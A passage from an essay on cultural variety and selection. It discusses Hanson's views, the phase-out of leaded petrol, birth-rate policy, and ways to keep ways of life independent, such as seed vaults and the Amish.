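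Other readers argued that science now does what selection used to do, so a society no longer needs to die of plague for its neighbours to learn about vaccines. Leaded petrol is a good example of a worldwide mistake that people corrected this way, without any culture having to fail first. From the 1920s, countries across the world added lead to petrol. In the 1970s, American researchers found that the lead in people's blood fell as the lead in petrol did. Governments banned leaded petrol one after another, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

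Lead was an easy case because a blood test showed the harm within a few years, everyone agreed that poisoning children was bad, and refiners had substitutes. Norms about family life take a generation or more to show their effects, and people disagree about which effects are bad. The Fore needed outsiders to end their funeral feasts, and there would have been no outsiders in a world where everyone held such feasts.

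A reader argued that governments already follow birth rates closely and would soon copy any country that found a cheap way to raise them. Hanson replied that the obstacle is willingness to pay, not knowledge. If he is right, more research would not help much, and neither would more cultural variety unless another society's success changed what people wanted.

### Variety without harsh competition

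The arguments for variety do not depend on war, famine or the death of cultures. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, the partly connected groups did better because their members worked separately and then visited one another, and no group defeated another. Maize recovered because seed companies had kept other lines, and cultural rescue needs only a neighbouring culture that survives. One can therefore consistently want many ways of life and reject the methods the Nuer used to replace the Dinka.

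Hanson would answer that variety without selection only produces more kinds of drift. He is right that somebody has to find out which ways of life work and give up the ones that don't. But people can do part of that by copying other cultures or moving between them, without destroying anyone. Copying and moving work badly for mistakes that take a century to show, though harsh competition would be even slower at the rates Soltis and his co-authors found in New Guinea.

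More variety is not always worth having either. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that the deep diversity that has declined includes slavery, child marriage and the killing of daughters who had sex before marriage. People can reasonably welcome the loss of those customs and still want countries to differ in how they organise schooling, inheritance, working hours or the care of the old. Insisting on a few common rules would give up some of the protection that variety provides, but judging by the arithmetic, a handful of independent cultures gives most of it.

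Keeping those cultures independent is harder. Since 2008, governments and research centres have stored more than a million seed samples in a vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen, in case their own collections are lost. People can't store a way of life in a vault, because someone has to live it and bring up children in it. The Amish baptise only adults, so young people can choose whether to join, and most do. But Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in 1972, so those who leave the community start with less schooling than their neighbours.
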